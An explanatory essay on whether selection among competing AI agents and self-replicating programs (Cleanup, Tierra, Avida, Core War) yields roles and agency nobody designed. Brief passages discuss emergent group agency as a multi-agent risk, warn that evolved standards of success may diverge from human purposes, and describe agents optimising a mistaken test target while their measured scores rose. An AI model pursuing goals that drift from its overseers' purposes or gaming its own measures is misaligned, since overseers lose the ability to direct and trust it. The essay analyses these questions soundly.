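# Evolution among competing AI agents, and whether it produces roles and agency nobody designed

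## Selection, niches, roles and agency

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives some return for them, such as reward points during training, money or computing time. When many agents share an environment, each agent's return depends on what the others do, and over time some behaviors spread while others disappear. Biologists explain such changes in living populations by natural selection, and since the early 1990s researchers have asked how far that explanation applies to programs.

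In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven copies of one small language model to play a game called Cleanup. The agents share a river that collects dirt and an orchard whose apples regrow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Eating apples raises the team's score, but cleaning the river doesn't raise it directly. Each copy had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the base model, whose own weights stayed fixed. All seven received the same team score. After training, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and ate none, and the seventh hardly moved.

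No label or reward term assigned jobs to the agents, but the split depended on the set-up. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they behaved alike, and the team collected an average of 0.1 apples per episode. When they had separate adapters but wrote out their actions freely instead of picking from a menu, all seven ate, and the biggest eater changed from one episode to the next. Mao and Perrault checked the agents' roles in only one training run, so it is unclear how regularly this split appears.

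Researchers disagree about whether a process like this counts as evolution, whether the roles were undesigned when the game already included a river and an orchard, and whether competition among agents could go further and produce agency that no designer intended. Some of the disagreement seems to arise because they use "evolution", "role" and "agency" in several senses, so the definitions need some care.

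### The conditions for evolution by selection

The standard statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance).

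While these principles hold, the population will evolve. They require a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism, and Lewontin expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. They do not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria growing in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. The principles apply even to molecules. In experiments that Lewontin describes, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube, with occasional mistakes. The ordinary RNA and a resistant mutant both doubled every minute without an inhibitor, but with one present the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. So fitness, meaning the number of copies or successors a variant leaves compared with its rivals, depends on the environment as well as on the variant.

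The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes several counterexamples that philosophers have found to the three principles. A population can satisfy all three and still not change, because selection is holding it at a stable mixture of variants. A variant can also spread by reproducing sooner, without having more offspring. Samir Okasha's objection matters most for AI. He argues that for selection to change a population, the parents with many offspring must also be the parents whose offspring resemble them. A popular AI model may have thousands of derivatives, but if the people who make them routinely train away one of its traits, the model's popularity won't spread that trait.

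Variants can also spread by luck, which biologists call drift. To avoid mistaking drift for selection, experimenters run a neutral condition, a control that keeps variation and inheritance but removes any link between a variant's performance and its chance of being copied.

Several things in AI could function as genes, and the table covers four of them. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, and its system prompt is the written instructions that guide it.

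| What passes on | How variants arise | Why some multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train a copy further, or merge models | People build on some models more than on others |
| System prompts | A person or an agent edits the text | Operators reuse the prompts of agents that did well |
| Code | A person or an agent rewrites the program | Versions that pass a test stay in the pool |
| Shared messages | Agents write, reword and combine them | Other agents take up some messages and ignore the rest |

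The best numbers come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which traced parentage among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. One IBM model headed a family of 147 spanning five generations. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as inheritance requires. But two "siblings" trained from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation would not produce. Developers chose the changes, which ran in consistent directions: licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, and language support from many languages to English alone. The study compared the models' metadata and documentation, not their weights, so some of the resemblance may be text that people copied along with the model.

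For code, the clearest case is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Lo and Zhao (2026) cite it in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* as an example of a system improving itself. Agents modify their own code, test the resulting versions and keep the successful changes for later generations, so it seems fair to call this evolution in the literal sense.

It is harder to judge whether shared messages satisfy Lewontin's principles. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to the company, about 10,000 agents reached it in about 88 hours and then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lo and Zhao report that the agents exchanged intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. Lewontin's principles can apply to findings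 that multiply this way, even if the agents themselves do not reproduce. Whether the principles were satisfied would depend on how faithfully the agents copied each other's findings, which a general description of the project does not establish.

Money can drive copying too. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, a blockchain experiment in which an AI agent may produce two child agents once its digital token reaches a set valuation.

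In all these cases, it matters who or what determines success. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which competition in an open environment determines success and nobody controls copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario. Spore.fun is somewhere in between, because its makers fixed the threshold, but buyers of the token determine which agents reach it and the community influences their offspring. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction useful but objected that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Mixed cases like Spore.fun lend some support to their objection.

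### Selection across a population and learning within an agent

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some inheritable variants leave more copies, or last longer, than others. It can happen without any individual changing. Learning is a change in an individual's own behaviour in response to experience, and it doesn't require reproduction.

By that standard, the agents in Cleanup did not evolve. The same seven agents were there from beginning to end, and none left a successor. They changed through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by a reward. Small random differences among the seven adapters grew until the agents were doing different jobs.

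The difference has consequences for speed. Lo and Zhao built a model in which every individual takes one of two actions each generation. One might picture sowing for a wet year or for a dry one. The weather is the same for everyone. Those who sowed correctly leave *m* offspring and the others leave none. If wet years come with probability *p*, and members of a lineage sow for wet with inherited probability *f*, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

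log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. Lo and Zhao then changed the climate and measured how many generations a population needed to recover.

Under selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt, because selection can only spread individuals who already have the right behaviour, and there may be very few of them. If individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, this initial rarity no longer matters. When each generation closes 1% of the remaining gap to the right behaviour, the population takes 223 generations on average to eliminate 99% of the loss. At 10% per generation, it takes 22. If agents also generate variants of themselves and keep the best one, the process is faster still. In the baseline simulation, it takes 6.2 generations with one variant and about 3.7 with twenty.

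AI systems can combine all of these mechanisms, since one program can directly copy what another has learned. Their evolution could therefore be much faster than anything in biology, which makes the standard of success more important. When Lo and Zhao had the agents test their variants against a mistaken target, extra search led them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance kept improving. Selection by real outcomes could eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

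*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) takes a broader view of evolution, arguing that ordinary neural-network training is already a process of variation and selection, in which gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights to reduce error) amplifies useful weight patterns and suppresses others. That may be a fair description of what happens inside one network, but gradient descent doesn't change which agents make up a population. Under this view, nearly all machine learning would also count as evolution, so the word would no longer distinguish the Darwin Gödel Machine from the seven agents in Cleanup.

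### The replicator equation

There is a good reason why people find learning and selection easy to confuse: in some cases they obey the same equation. The replicator equation describes how the share of each type in a population changes when types reproduce in proportion to their payoff. In its simplest discrete form,

next share = share × payoff ÷ mean payoff.

A type that earns more than average grows, and one that earns less shrinks.

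Suppose ten agents choose each round between two fields. Field A yields 60 a round and field B yields 40, and the agents in a field divide its yield equally. Five start in each, so those in A earn 60 ÷ 5 = 12, those in B earn 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and the mean is 10. Each field's share of the agents is then multiplied by what its agents earn divided by the mean, so A's share becomes 0.5 × 12 ÷ 10 = 0.6 and B's becomes 0.5 × 8 ÷ 10 = 0.4. With six agents in A and four in B, everyone earns 10 and the shares stop changing. Nobody would gain by moving, either, because an agent that moved from A to B would be one of five there and earn 8, and one that moved from B to A would be one of seven and earn about 8.6.

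The population settles in a single step only because the example is so simple. Each field's yield is fixed, so its next share of agents equals its share of the combined yield. Each field also yields more per agent when fewer agents use it, and this does carry over to other cases. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can keep two types in a population indefinitely where otherwise one would take over.

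In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by moving alone. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* states that every Nash equilibrium is a steady state of the replicator equation and every stable steady state is a Nash equilibrium, although some systems never settle. An unstable steady state need not be a Nash equilibrium. If all ten agents begin in A, each earns 6, and any of them could earn 40 by moving to B. But B's share stays at zero because the equation only multiplies existing shares. If one of the ten starts in B instead, B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the next step. This illustrates Lewontin's requirement that a population must contain variation for selection to act on.

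Reinforcement learning can follow the same arithmetic without any reproduction. Take a single agent that chooses action *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a rule known as cross-learning, after taking an action and earning *u*, the agent raises that action's probability by *αu*(1 − *p*) and lowers every other action's probability by *αup*, where *p* is the current probability of the action in question and *α* is a small step size. Averaged over everything the agent might do, the change in *pᵢ* comes to

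*αpᵢ* × (payoff of *i* − mean payoff).

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population changes in proportion to that share times the type's fitness advantage over the mean. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a reinforcement learning process converges to the continuous-time replicator equation as its steps become very small. Here the population is the set of actions available to one agent, and each action's share is the probability that the agent chooses it.

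Learning matches the replicator equation for some learning rules and not for others. In the working-paper version of Börgers and Sarin's *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, the match holds under certain conditions. The convergence also covers only a fixed stretch of time, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Another common learning rule, in which agents deliberately keep exploring, produces the replicator equation plus an extra term that behaves like mutation. A graph of behaviours rising and falling among AI agents is therefore weak evidence of evolution, since learning alone could have produced the same curves. Distinguishing evolution from learning requires checking whether anything was copied.

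### Where niches and roles come from

The designer supplied fields A and B and set the value of each. Those two values determine the final split, with six agents working field A and four working field B, though nobody assigned the agents to fields. A niche is a way of getting resources from an environment, and both niches here existed before any agent arrived.

Much the same is true of Cleanup. The game's designers made a river that needs cleaning and an orchard that depends on the river being clean. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger language model, drafted the agents' menu of options from the game's source code, and the menu included eating an apple and cleaning dirt. Mao and Perrault fixed the jobs but left open who would do which.

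Other agents can also create a niche. Garrido-Merchán works through the classic hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and with injury counted as a loss of 4, each gets −1 on average. A lone hawk among doves does very well, but only because there are doves to take from. As hawks multiply, they do less well, until half the population are hawks and every animal averages 0.5, half of what it would get in a population of doves only. Selection has made the population worse off, and no agent controls the process. The designer still has some influence, since the final share of hawks depends on the ratio of the prize to the loss from injury. In more striking cases, nobody planned the niche itself, as with the parasites that appeared in Tierra, a world of self-replicating programs from the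 early 1990s.

An unspecified role requires more than a niche. It is a stable difference in what agents do that no reward term, instruction or rule assigned. The replicator equation cannot establish that such a role exists. A share of 0.6 in field A could mean that the same six of the ten agents always go there, or that all ten choose A with probability 0.6 each round. In the second case, there is no difference between the agents. They would also coordinate badly, splitting exactly six and four in only about a quarter of rounds. Finding roles therefore requires following individual agents over time.

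Roles need not be useful either. Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of agents to cook in a kitchen where each could do the whole job alone. One agent loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled every later stage, while the other waited in 72% of its choices. The team scored highly even though the second agent's role was mostly to wait. In a different kitchen, where neither agent could finish a soup without the other, the same training led the agents to hand off work.

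The evidence is mixed on whether language-model agents divide up work by themselves, as their training on text about human organisations might lead one to expect. Frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev write roles into the prompts, as *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) notes. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed such role instructions from teams solving mathematics problems. Across the three models tested, every agent in a team put forward its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles and at least 84.6% without them. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, since the version without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer.

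*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports the opposite result, with agents settling into stable specialities without central coordination. Its measure of lock-in reached 0.972 even when the agents had symmetric skills. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising agents also specialised, but they reinvented their specialities for each task, so eight agents went through 5,006 different role names. These specialities do not count as roles if a role has to be stable.

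Crowding probably explains some of this variety. In the two fields, and in Cleanup, an extra agent doing the popular job adds little or nothing, and some agent has to do the other job. When several agents answer the same mathematics problem, an agent loses nothing by giving a duplicate answer, so there is no pressure to do something else.

### Three meanings of undesigned agency

Agency is the pursuit of a goal by adjusting one's actions to circumstances, so consistent behaviour alone does not show it. Before training, the base model in Cleanup chose the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its 5,250 decisions, but it did not adjust to its surroundings. It fired at bare sand to the west when the only dirt lay to the north, fired when there was no dirt in view, and never turned to aim.

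People who warn of "agency nobody designed" may mean any of three things. One is that an individual agent acquires a goal that was in neither its reward nor its prompt. The trained cleaners in Cleanup were rewarded for apples, yet they cleaned the river. Cleaning may still have been only a means to apples, or it may have become a habit or a goal in its own right. Apple counts and maps of where the agents went cannot distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to put a cleaner where a clean river yields no apples and see whether it keeps cleaning, and whether it finds new ways to clean when the old ones fail. This kind of agency doesn't require a population, since a single agent trained alone could also acquire such a goal.

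A second possibility is that a population adapts as if it had a goal that none of its members has. In Lo and Zhao's model, suppose 70% of years are wet. An individual that always sows for wet years leaves 0.7*m* offspring on average, while one that does so 70% of the time leaves only 0.58*m*. But a lineage in which everyone always sows for wet years dies out in the first dry year, and the lineages that last are those in which some members sow for wet years and others for dry. A surviving lineage therefore appears to be managing risk, although its members have no view about risk and simply act on inherited probabilities. The hawk–dove game shows that the apparent goal need not be good for the population, let alone for the people running it.

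The third meaning is that a group itself becomes an agent, pursuing a goal in ways not reducible to the separate goals of its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats "emergent agency" as a risk factor separate from selection pressures, and defines it as qualitatively new goals or capabilities arising from collections of agents. New goals and new capabilities are better kept apart, because groups gain new capabilities easily. Three cleaners and three eaters can keep an orchard productive, which no eater could manage while eating full-time, and 10,000 agents can work out a proposed solution to a famous problem in under four days. Neither group had a goal of its own, since Mao and Perrault chose the team score and OpenAI chose the problem. Claiming that a group has a new goal is a much stronger claim. Researchers have devised formal tests for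 it, and large numbers of agents working well together do not establish it.

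## Self-replicating programs that evolved parasites

Cleanup's designers supplied its jobs in advance, whereas Tierra started with one short program that could only copy itself. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s and describes it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). It is a simulated computer, a design he chose partly to avoid breeding real computer viruses. Typically within the first few million instructions of a run, some of the program's descendants had become parasites on others.

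### How Tierra works

In most runs Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. The original program, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long and copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of free memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which writes the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
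4. It divides. The new program gets its own processor and starts to run, while the parent goes back to step 2.

The programs take turns running, a few instructions at a time. After about 400,000 instructions the soup holds some 375 programs, and a routine called the reaper starts to free space. Newborn programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the program at the top. A program moves up the queue when one of its instructions fails, so badly flawed programs tend to die early, but every program's risk of removal rises with age.

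At first, variation comes from errors. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and, less often, flips bits at random across the soup. In an ordinary machine language, almost any error like this would break the program, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A program jumps by giving a short pattern, and Tierra looks for the nearest complementary pattern in memory, much as molecules bind to others with a complementary shape.

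A variant spreads in Tierra if it leaves more copies than others before the reaper deletes it. Nothing scores the programs, but Ray's settings still favoured some variants over others. Giving every program the same running time per turn helps short programs, because they have less to copy, while making the time proportional to length favours neither short nor long ones. Small parasites proliferated in the runs that favoured short programs, and Ray explored the ecology in detail only in those runs.

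### From the ancestor to parasites and cheats

The first parasite Ray describes can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copy procedure begins with the marker 1100. A flip in the third position turns this into 1110, the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, leaving out the copy procedure.

Its offspring cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs read and run code in each other's memory, and only stops them from writing there. When the short program calls for a copy procedure it doesn't have, Tierra searches the surrounding memory, usually as far as 200 to 400 instructions away. If a neighbour's copy procedure is within that range, the parasite runs it. This doesn't harm the neighbour directly, but the neighbour now has a competitor with 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

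Other types followed, and the table gives the length of one example of each.

| Type | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself with its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Parasite that overcomes resistance | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
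| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself, and captures the processors of parasites that run its code |
| Social hyperparasite | 61 | Copies itself only when it lies next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Lies between social programs and captures control as it passes |

Ray tested several of these types against each other. The ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely in a stable cycle. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within reach, so their calls failed. The reaper then removed them and the hosts recovered. When placed between two resistant hosts, the same parasite multiplied a little and then disappeared. Ray also tried fifteen parasites of length 51 against the resistant host, and fourteen failed. The one that succeeded was a direct descendant of the original parasite in which seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one.

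The hyperparasite exploits the parasite's dependence on other programs' code. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copy procedure, control then passes to code that loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, instead of returning to the parasite. From then on, that processor makes hyperparasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs, in which Ray found some that could reproduce only in groups. Each of these social programs jumps to a marker at the end of the program before it in memory, and control then continues to the social program's own first instruction. Using shorter markers, the social programs became 24% shorter than the ancestor. But because control now passed between neighbours, a cheat program located between them could take control.

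None of these ways of living was available at the start. In a soup with no hosts, the 45-instruction program would have found no copy procedure and left no offspring. Its niche appeared with the hosts and shrinks whenever they become scarce. The hyperparasite depends on parasites for its extra processor time, and the cheat depends on social programs. Ray (1996) explains more generally in *Ecological Evolution* that the organisms are themselves a predominant feature of the environment, so other organisms can adapt to them.

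Ray made parasitism possible by letting programs in Tierra run each other's code, which this parasite needed to exist. He wrote in 1991 that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between programs can occur. But he did not program the parasite, even though he wrote 44 of its 45 instructions. The parasite fits the definition of an unspecified role because the difference between parasite and host is stable and heritable, and no rule assigned it.

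The parasites also helped other types survive. Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting mixture, 16 remained, including the parasite's.

### Avida, where experimenters choose the rewards

Avida, a later system, also has self-copying programs that mutate, but experimenters can reward them for particular computations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complexity evolves. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor on a grid. Each new program replaced whatever was in its parent's cell or a neighbouring one.

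The researchers chose nine logical operations on strings of 32 bits. The first time a program performed one of them, its running speed went up by a fixed factor, from 2 for the simplest operations to 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The rewards multiply, so a program that performed all nine would run about 33 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

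EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none, although these populations tried more variants. They also tested 36 reward schemes that each left out one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of 360 populations overall. So EQU evolved only when some simpler operations were also rewarded, but no single operation or pair of operations was essential.

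Fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. The step before it had destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation, EQU disappeared.

Avida falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because people decide much of what counts as success while the programs copy themselves. The experimenters set EQU as the goal, but nobody designed the code that achieved it.

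In that experiment, a reward stayed the same however many programs collected it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, limited the rewards. Each of the nine operations drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and ran down as programs used it. The population stayed at 3,000 and had no spatial structure, so no type could survive through physical separation from its competitors.

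At intermediate rates of supply, as many as six types coexisted. In the community that Chow and colleagues describe in most detail, each type used at least one resource more than any other type did. When they reintroduced a type in small numbers, it grew back to a steady level because its resources had gone underused, just as an agent in the two fields gets more from the less crowded one. When supply was very low, the benefit of a new operation was too small to make up for the work of performing it. When supply was very high, crowding no longer mattered and the fastest-copying type took over. The experimenters supplied the nine niches but did not determine how the types would divide them.

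Avida can also include parasites, but unlike in Tierra, the designers supply the parasite's role. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that a free-living program in Avida cannot evolve into a parasite, nor can a parasite evolve into a free-living program. Evolution only changes how parasites carry out their role.

Even so, these parasites had a large effect. In the experiments in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), a parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its operations, and then took 80% of the host's running time. Hosts were rewarded no more for hard operations than for easy ones. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations that evolved alongside parasites, and in none of the 50 without them.

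Zaman and colleagues found that parasites came to perform four or five operations each, so hosts could not escape by going back to an old operation and had to find a new, usually harder one. When the researchers froze the parasite population halfway, or replayed changes recorded in an earlier run, hosts became less complex than they did with parasites that kept evolving in response. Parasites thus had much of the effect that graded rewards had in 2003, although the experimenters still supplied the list of possible operations.

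### Replicators from random programs

A person wrote the ancestor in both Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without an ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, in a language where only 10 of the 256 byte values are instructions. The soup has no births, deaths or scores. In each round, the computer joins randomly chosen pairs end to end, runs each pair as a single program, and then separates the halves. The code can overwrite either half as it runs.

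In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran experiments with the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80. In these, several variants of an early replicator formed a small ecosystem, but replicators with a better copying method usually displaced them. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

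The 2024 paper credited the replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than to random mutation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the 2024 researchers, revise that conclusion in *BFF*. They point out that the earlier method detected replicators only once they had taken over. Using a direct test for self-replication, they found that the soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared, compared with 29 million for uniformly random strings. But random strings took only 94,000 when about half their bytes were instructions and one other useful value was included.

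A replicator still cannot spread unless programs interact. When Knierim and colleagues blocked certain kinds of copying between programs, replicators still appeared but did not take over. So the first replicator seems to be largely a matter of luck, with odds that depend on the language, and selection among replicators begins afterwards. The designers still influence those odds, because they choose the language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point when it contrasts the fixed interpreter of Computational Life with Barricelli's simulations, where the rules of interaction themselves defined the system.

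### Core War with a language model

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others by making them execute a fatal instruction. Ray thought Core War programs could replicate but were unlikely to evolve, because random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it. Other researchers later evolved warriors, though most of their methods worked only in small memories.

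*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to read a warrior's code and rewrite it in a way that might improve it. Ray had redesigned the programming language so that random errors would do less damage. Kumar and colleagues kept Core War's language and replaced the random errors with the model's informed guesses.

Each round searches for a warrior that does well in a battle against the winners of all earlier rounds. The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. A battle between two warriors is worth two points in total, spread evenly over the available time and split equally at each moment among the warriors still running. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5.

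The search also sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one in each category. These categories are niches that the researchers put in by hand. When the researchers merged the categories into one, the search did worse. Digital Red Queen is a breeder scenario throughout, since the researchers set the score and their software decides which warriors to keep.

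Training against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs. Together these warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the designs, but each one beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Warriors evolved against a growing list of predecessors became more general over the rounds, doing better against human designs not used in their training.

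### Whether separate runs converged

Kumar and colleagues ran the multi-round version 96 times from different starting warriors. They measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human designs, and compared code using a model that turns text into lists of numbers. Over the rounds, warriors from different runs came to behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, visible only when they pooled many runs, and at the fitted rate it would take exponentially many rounds to complete. It is also less surprising than it might first appear, because two warriors could get similar scores with different tactics, and all the runs used the same language model and scoring rule.

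The Avida results show a similar split. The 23 populations that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach it, and Lenski and colleagues estimated that the minimum number of instructions needed to perform it ranged from 17 to 43 across populations. In the resource experiment, the coexisting types divided the nine resources differently from run to run, and Chow and colleagues found no obvious rule for how they did so.

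Parasites appeared repeatedly in Tierra, but Ray reports that programs in only one run evolved a new way of measuring their own length. They lost their end marker, measured the distance from their beginning to a marker in the middle, and doubled it. Separate runs tended to produce similar abilities or ways of living, but with different code. If that holds more widely, it should be easier to predict that something will fill a niche than to predict how it will do so.

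### The objection that artificial evolution stalls

Ray proposed that a system is alive if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which roughly means that it keeps producing new forms. Critics say Tierra's evolution is not open-ended. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that Tierra and Avida produced a rich diversity of organisms at first, but that they "ultimately peter out". *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that Tierra's programs fail Ray's own definition of life. If the critics are right, competition among programs may produce a few roles nobody designed and then little more.

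Some of the experimenters' own results support them. In Ray's longest runs, where program length gave no built-in advantage, lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Lengths then jumped to roughly 400 to 800 within one or two million instructions. Further upheavals followed, but none produced a lasting move to a substantially larger range, and two communities died out. The number of types in the experiments by Chow and colleagues levelled off. Change also slowed in Digital Red Queen, partly because the setup makes each new warrior a smaller fraction of the opposition than the last.

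One reply is that evolution stalls when organisms have too little to adapt to, and that continually evolving opponents can give them more. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, report open-ended growth of complexity in simulated predators and prey. They attribute this growth to genetic operations that work the same way regardless of an organism's complexity. The Avida parasites also support this reply, since they pushed hosts towards harder operations long after hosts without parasites had stopped improving much. But EQU was the hardest operation on the experimenters' list, so hosts had no harder one to evolve. The experiment shows that coevolution can sustain progress for longer, but not that progress can continue indefinitely.

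Another reply is that nobody has a satisfactory test for stalling. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) says that there is no full consensus on what open-ended evolution is, and that some of the measures make sense only in Avida. *TerraLingua* (2026) says that most definitions require researchers to specify in advance what they will measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. A researcher who measures only program length, for example, could easily miss a new relationship between programs of the same length. This is a fair point, but it weakens reports of endless novelty just as much.

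Researchers have also proposed ways to build worlds that would not stall. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) lists several conditions, including no upper limit on how large and complex individuals can become. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve at once in a shared ecosystem, instead of adding one champion at a time. According to *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024), the difficulty of building models that do not stall suggests profound blind spots in our understanding of natural evolution.

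The objection seems broadly right about Tierra and Avida as people have run them, but its implications for language-model agents are less clear. Variation in Tierra came from random errors and, once parasites had evolved, also from their sloppy copying, which moved pieces of code between programs. A language model can make informed changes instead. But the Core War experiment used a language model, and its warriors still changed less with each round.

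### Function and agency in a parasite

Ray described Tierra's programs as if they had aims. He wrote that the parasite calls its host's copy procedure "with the expectation that control will return", and he told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger in 1992 that the programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other".

If agency means pursuing a goal by adjusting one's actions to circumstances, the parasite has very little of it. It responds to its surroundings in one way, by running whichever matching copy procedure is nearest. But Tierra's operating system does the searching, and the parasite has no other method if the search fails. Stronger evidence is that after a hyperparasite captures the parasite's processor, the processor keeps copying the hyperparasite. A program pursuing its own reproduction would need some way to detect that it was copying the wrong thing, and the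 parasite has none.

Function is a better description. Biologists often take a trait's function to be the effect that explains why selection kept it. The seven extra instructions in the 51-instruction parasite probably have a function in this sense, if they allowed it to persist among resistant hosts. The first parasite is a less clear case, because it inherited its call for a copy procedure from the ancestor, and Ray wrote that call so that the ancestor could find its own procedure. Running a neighbour's procedure was at first a side effect of a copying error, and it became a function only when parasite lineages persisted because of it.

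Programs that resist parasites appear after the parasites do, and then parasites appear that overcome the resistance. Each new type began as an accidental change to some program's code, and competition for memory and running time determined which changes lasted. The population as a whole looks more purposeful than any of its members because the sequence resembles two sides planning their moves against each other.

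Ray goes further and claims that the programs create their own standards of success. At first a program could do better only by copying itself more efficiently. Once parasites existed, resisting them also helped, though nobody had written that into Tierra. Ray's claim seems correct, but a new standard of success for a lineage isn't a goal that any program pursues. The new standard may still matter to the people running the system. Ray quotes a warning by the theorist Peter Cariani that devices whose standards evolve in this way "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because those standards might diverge from ours. That divergence can require very little, since the 45-instruction parasite needed only one flipped bit and a neighbour whose code it could run.

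## Game-playing agents trained against each other

Tierra's hosts and parasites changed because some programs left more copies than others. Learning agents can go through a similar back-and-forth without reproducing, as long as their opponents learn too. Researchers usually arrange this through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. They used it to train TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program, in the 1990s, and DeepMind later used it to train its Go program, AlphaGo.

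### How opponents set each other problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses Go to explain why opponents matter. If one person plays alone on a 19 × 19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, the best solution is to line the edge. After finding it, the player has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the result is a game people have studied for millennia.

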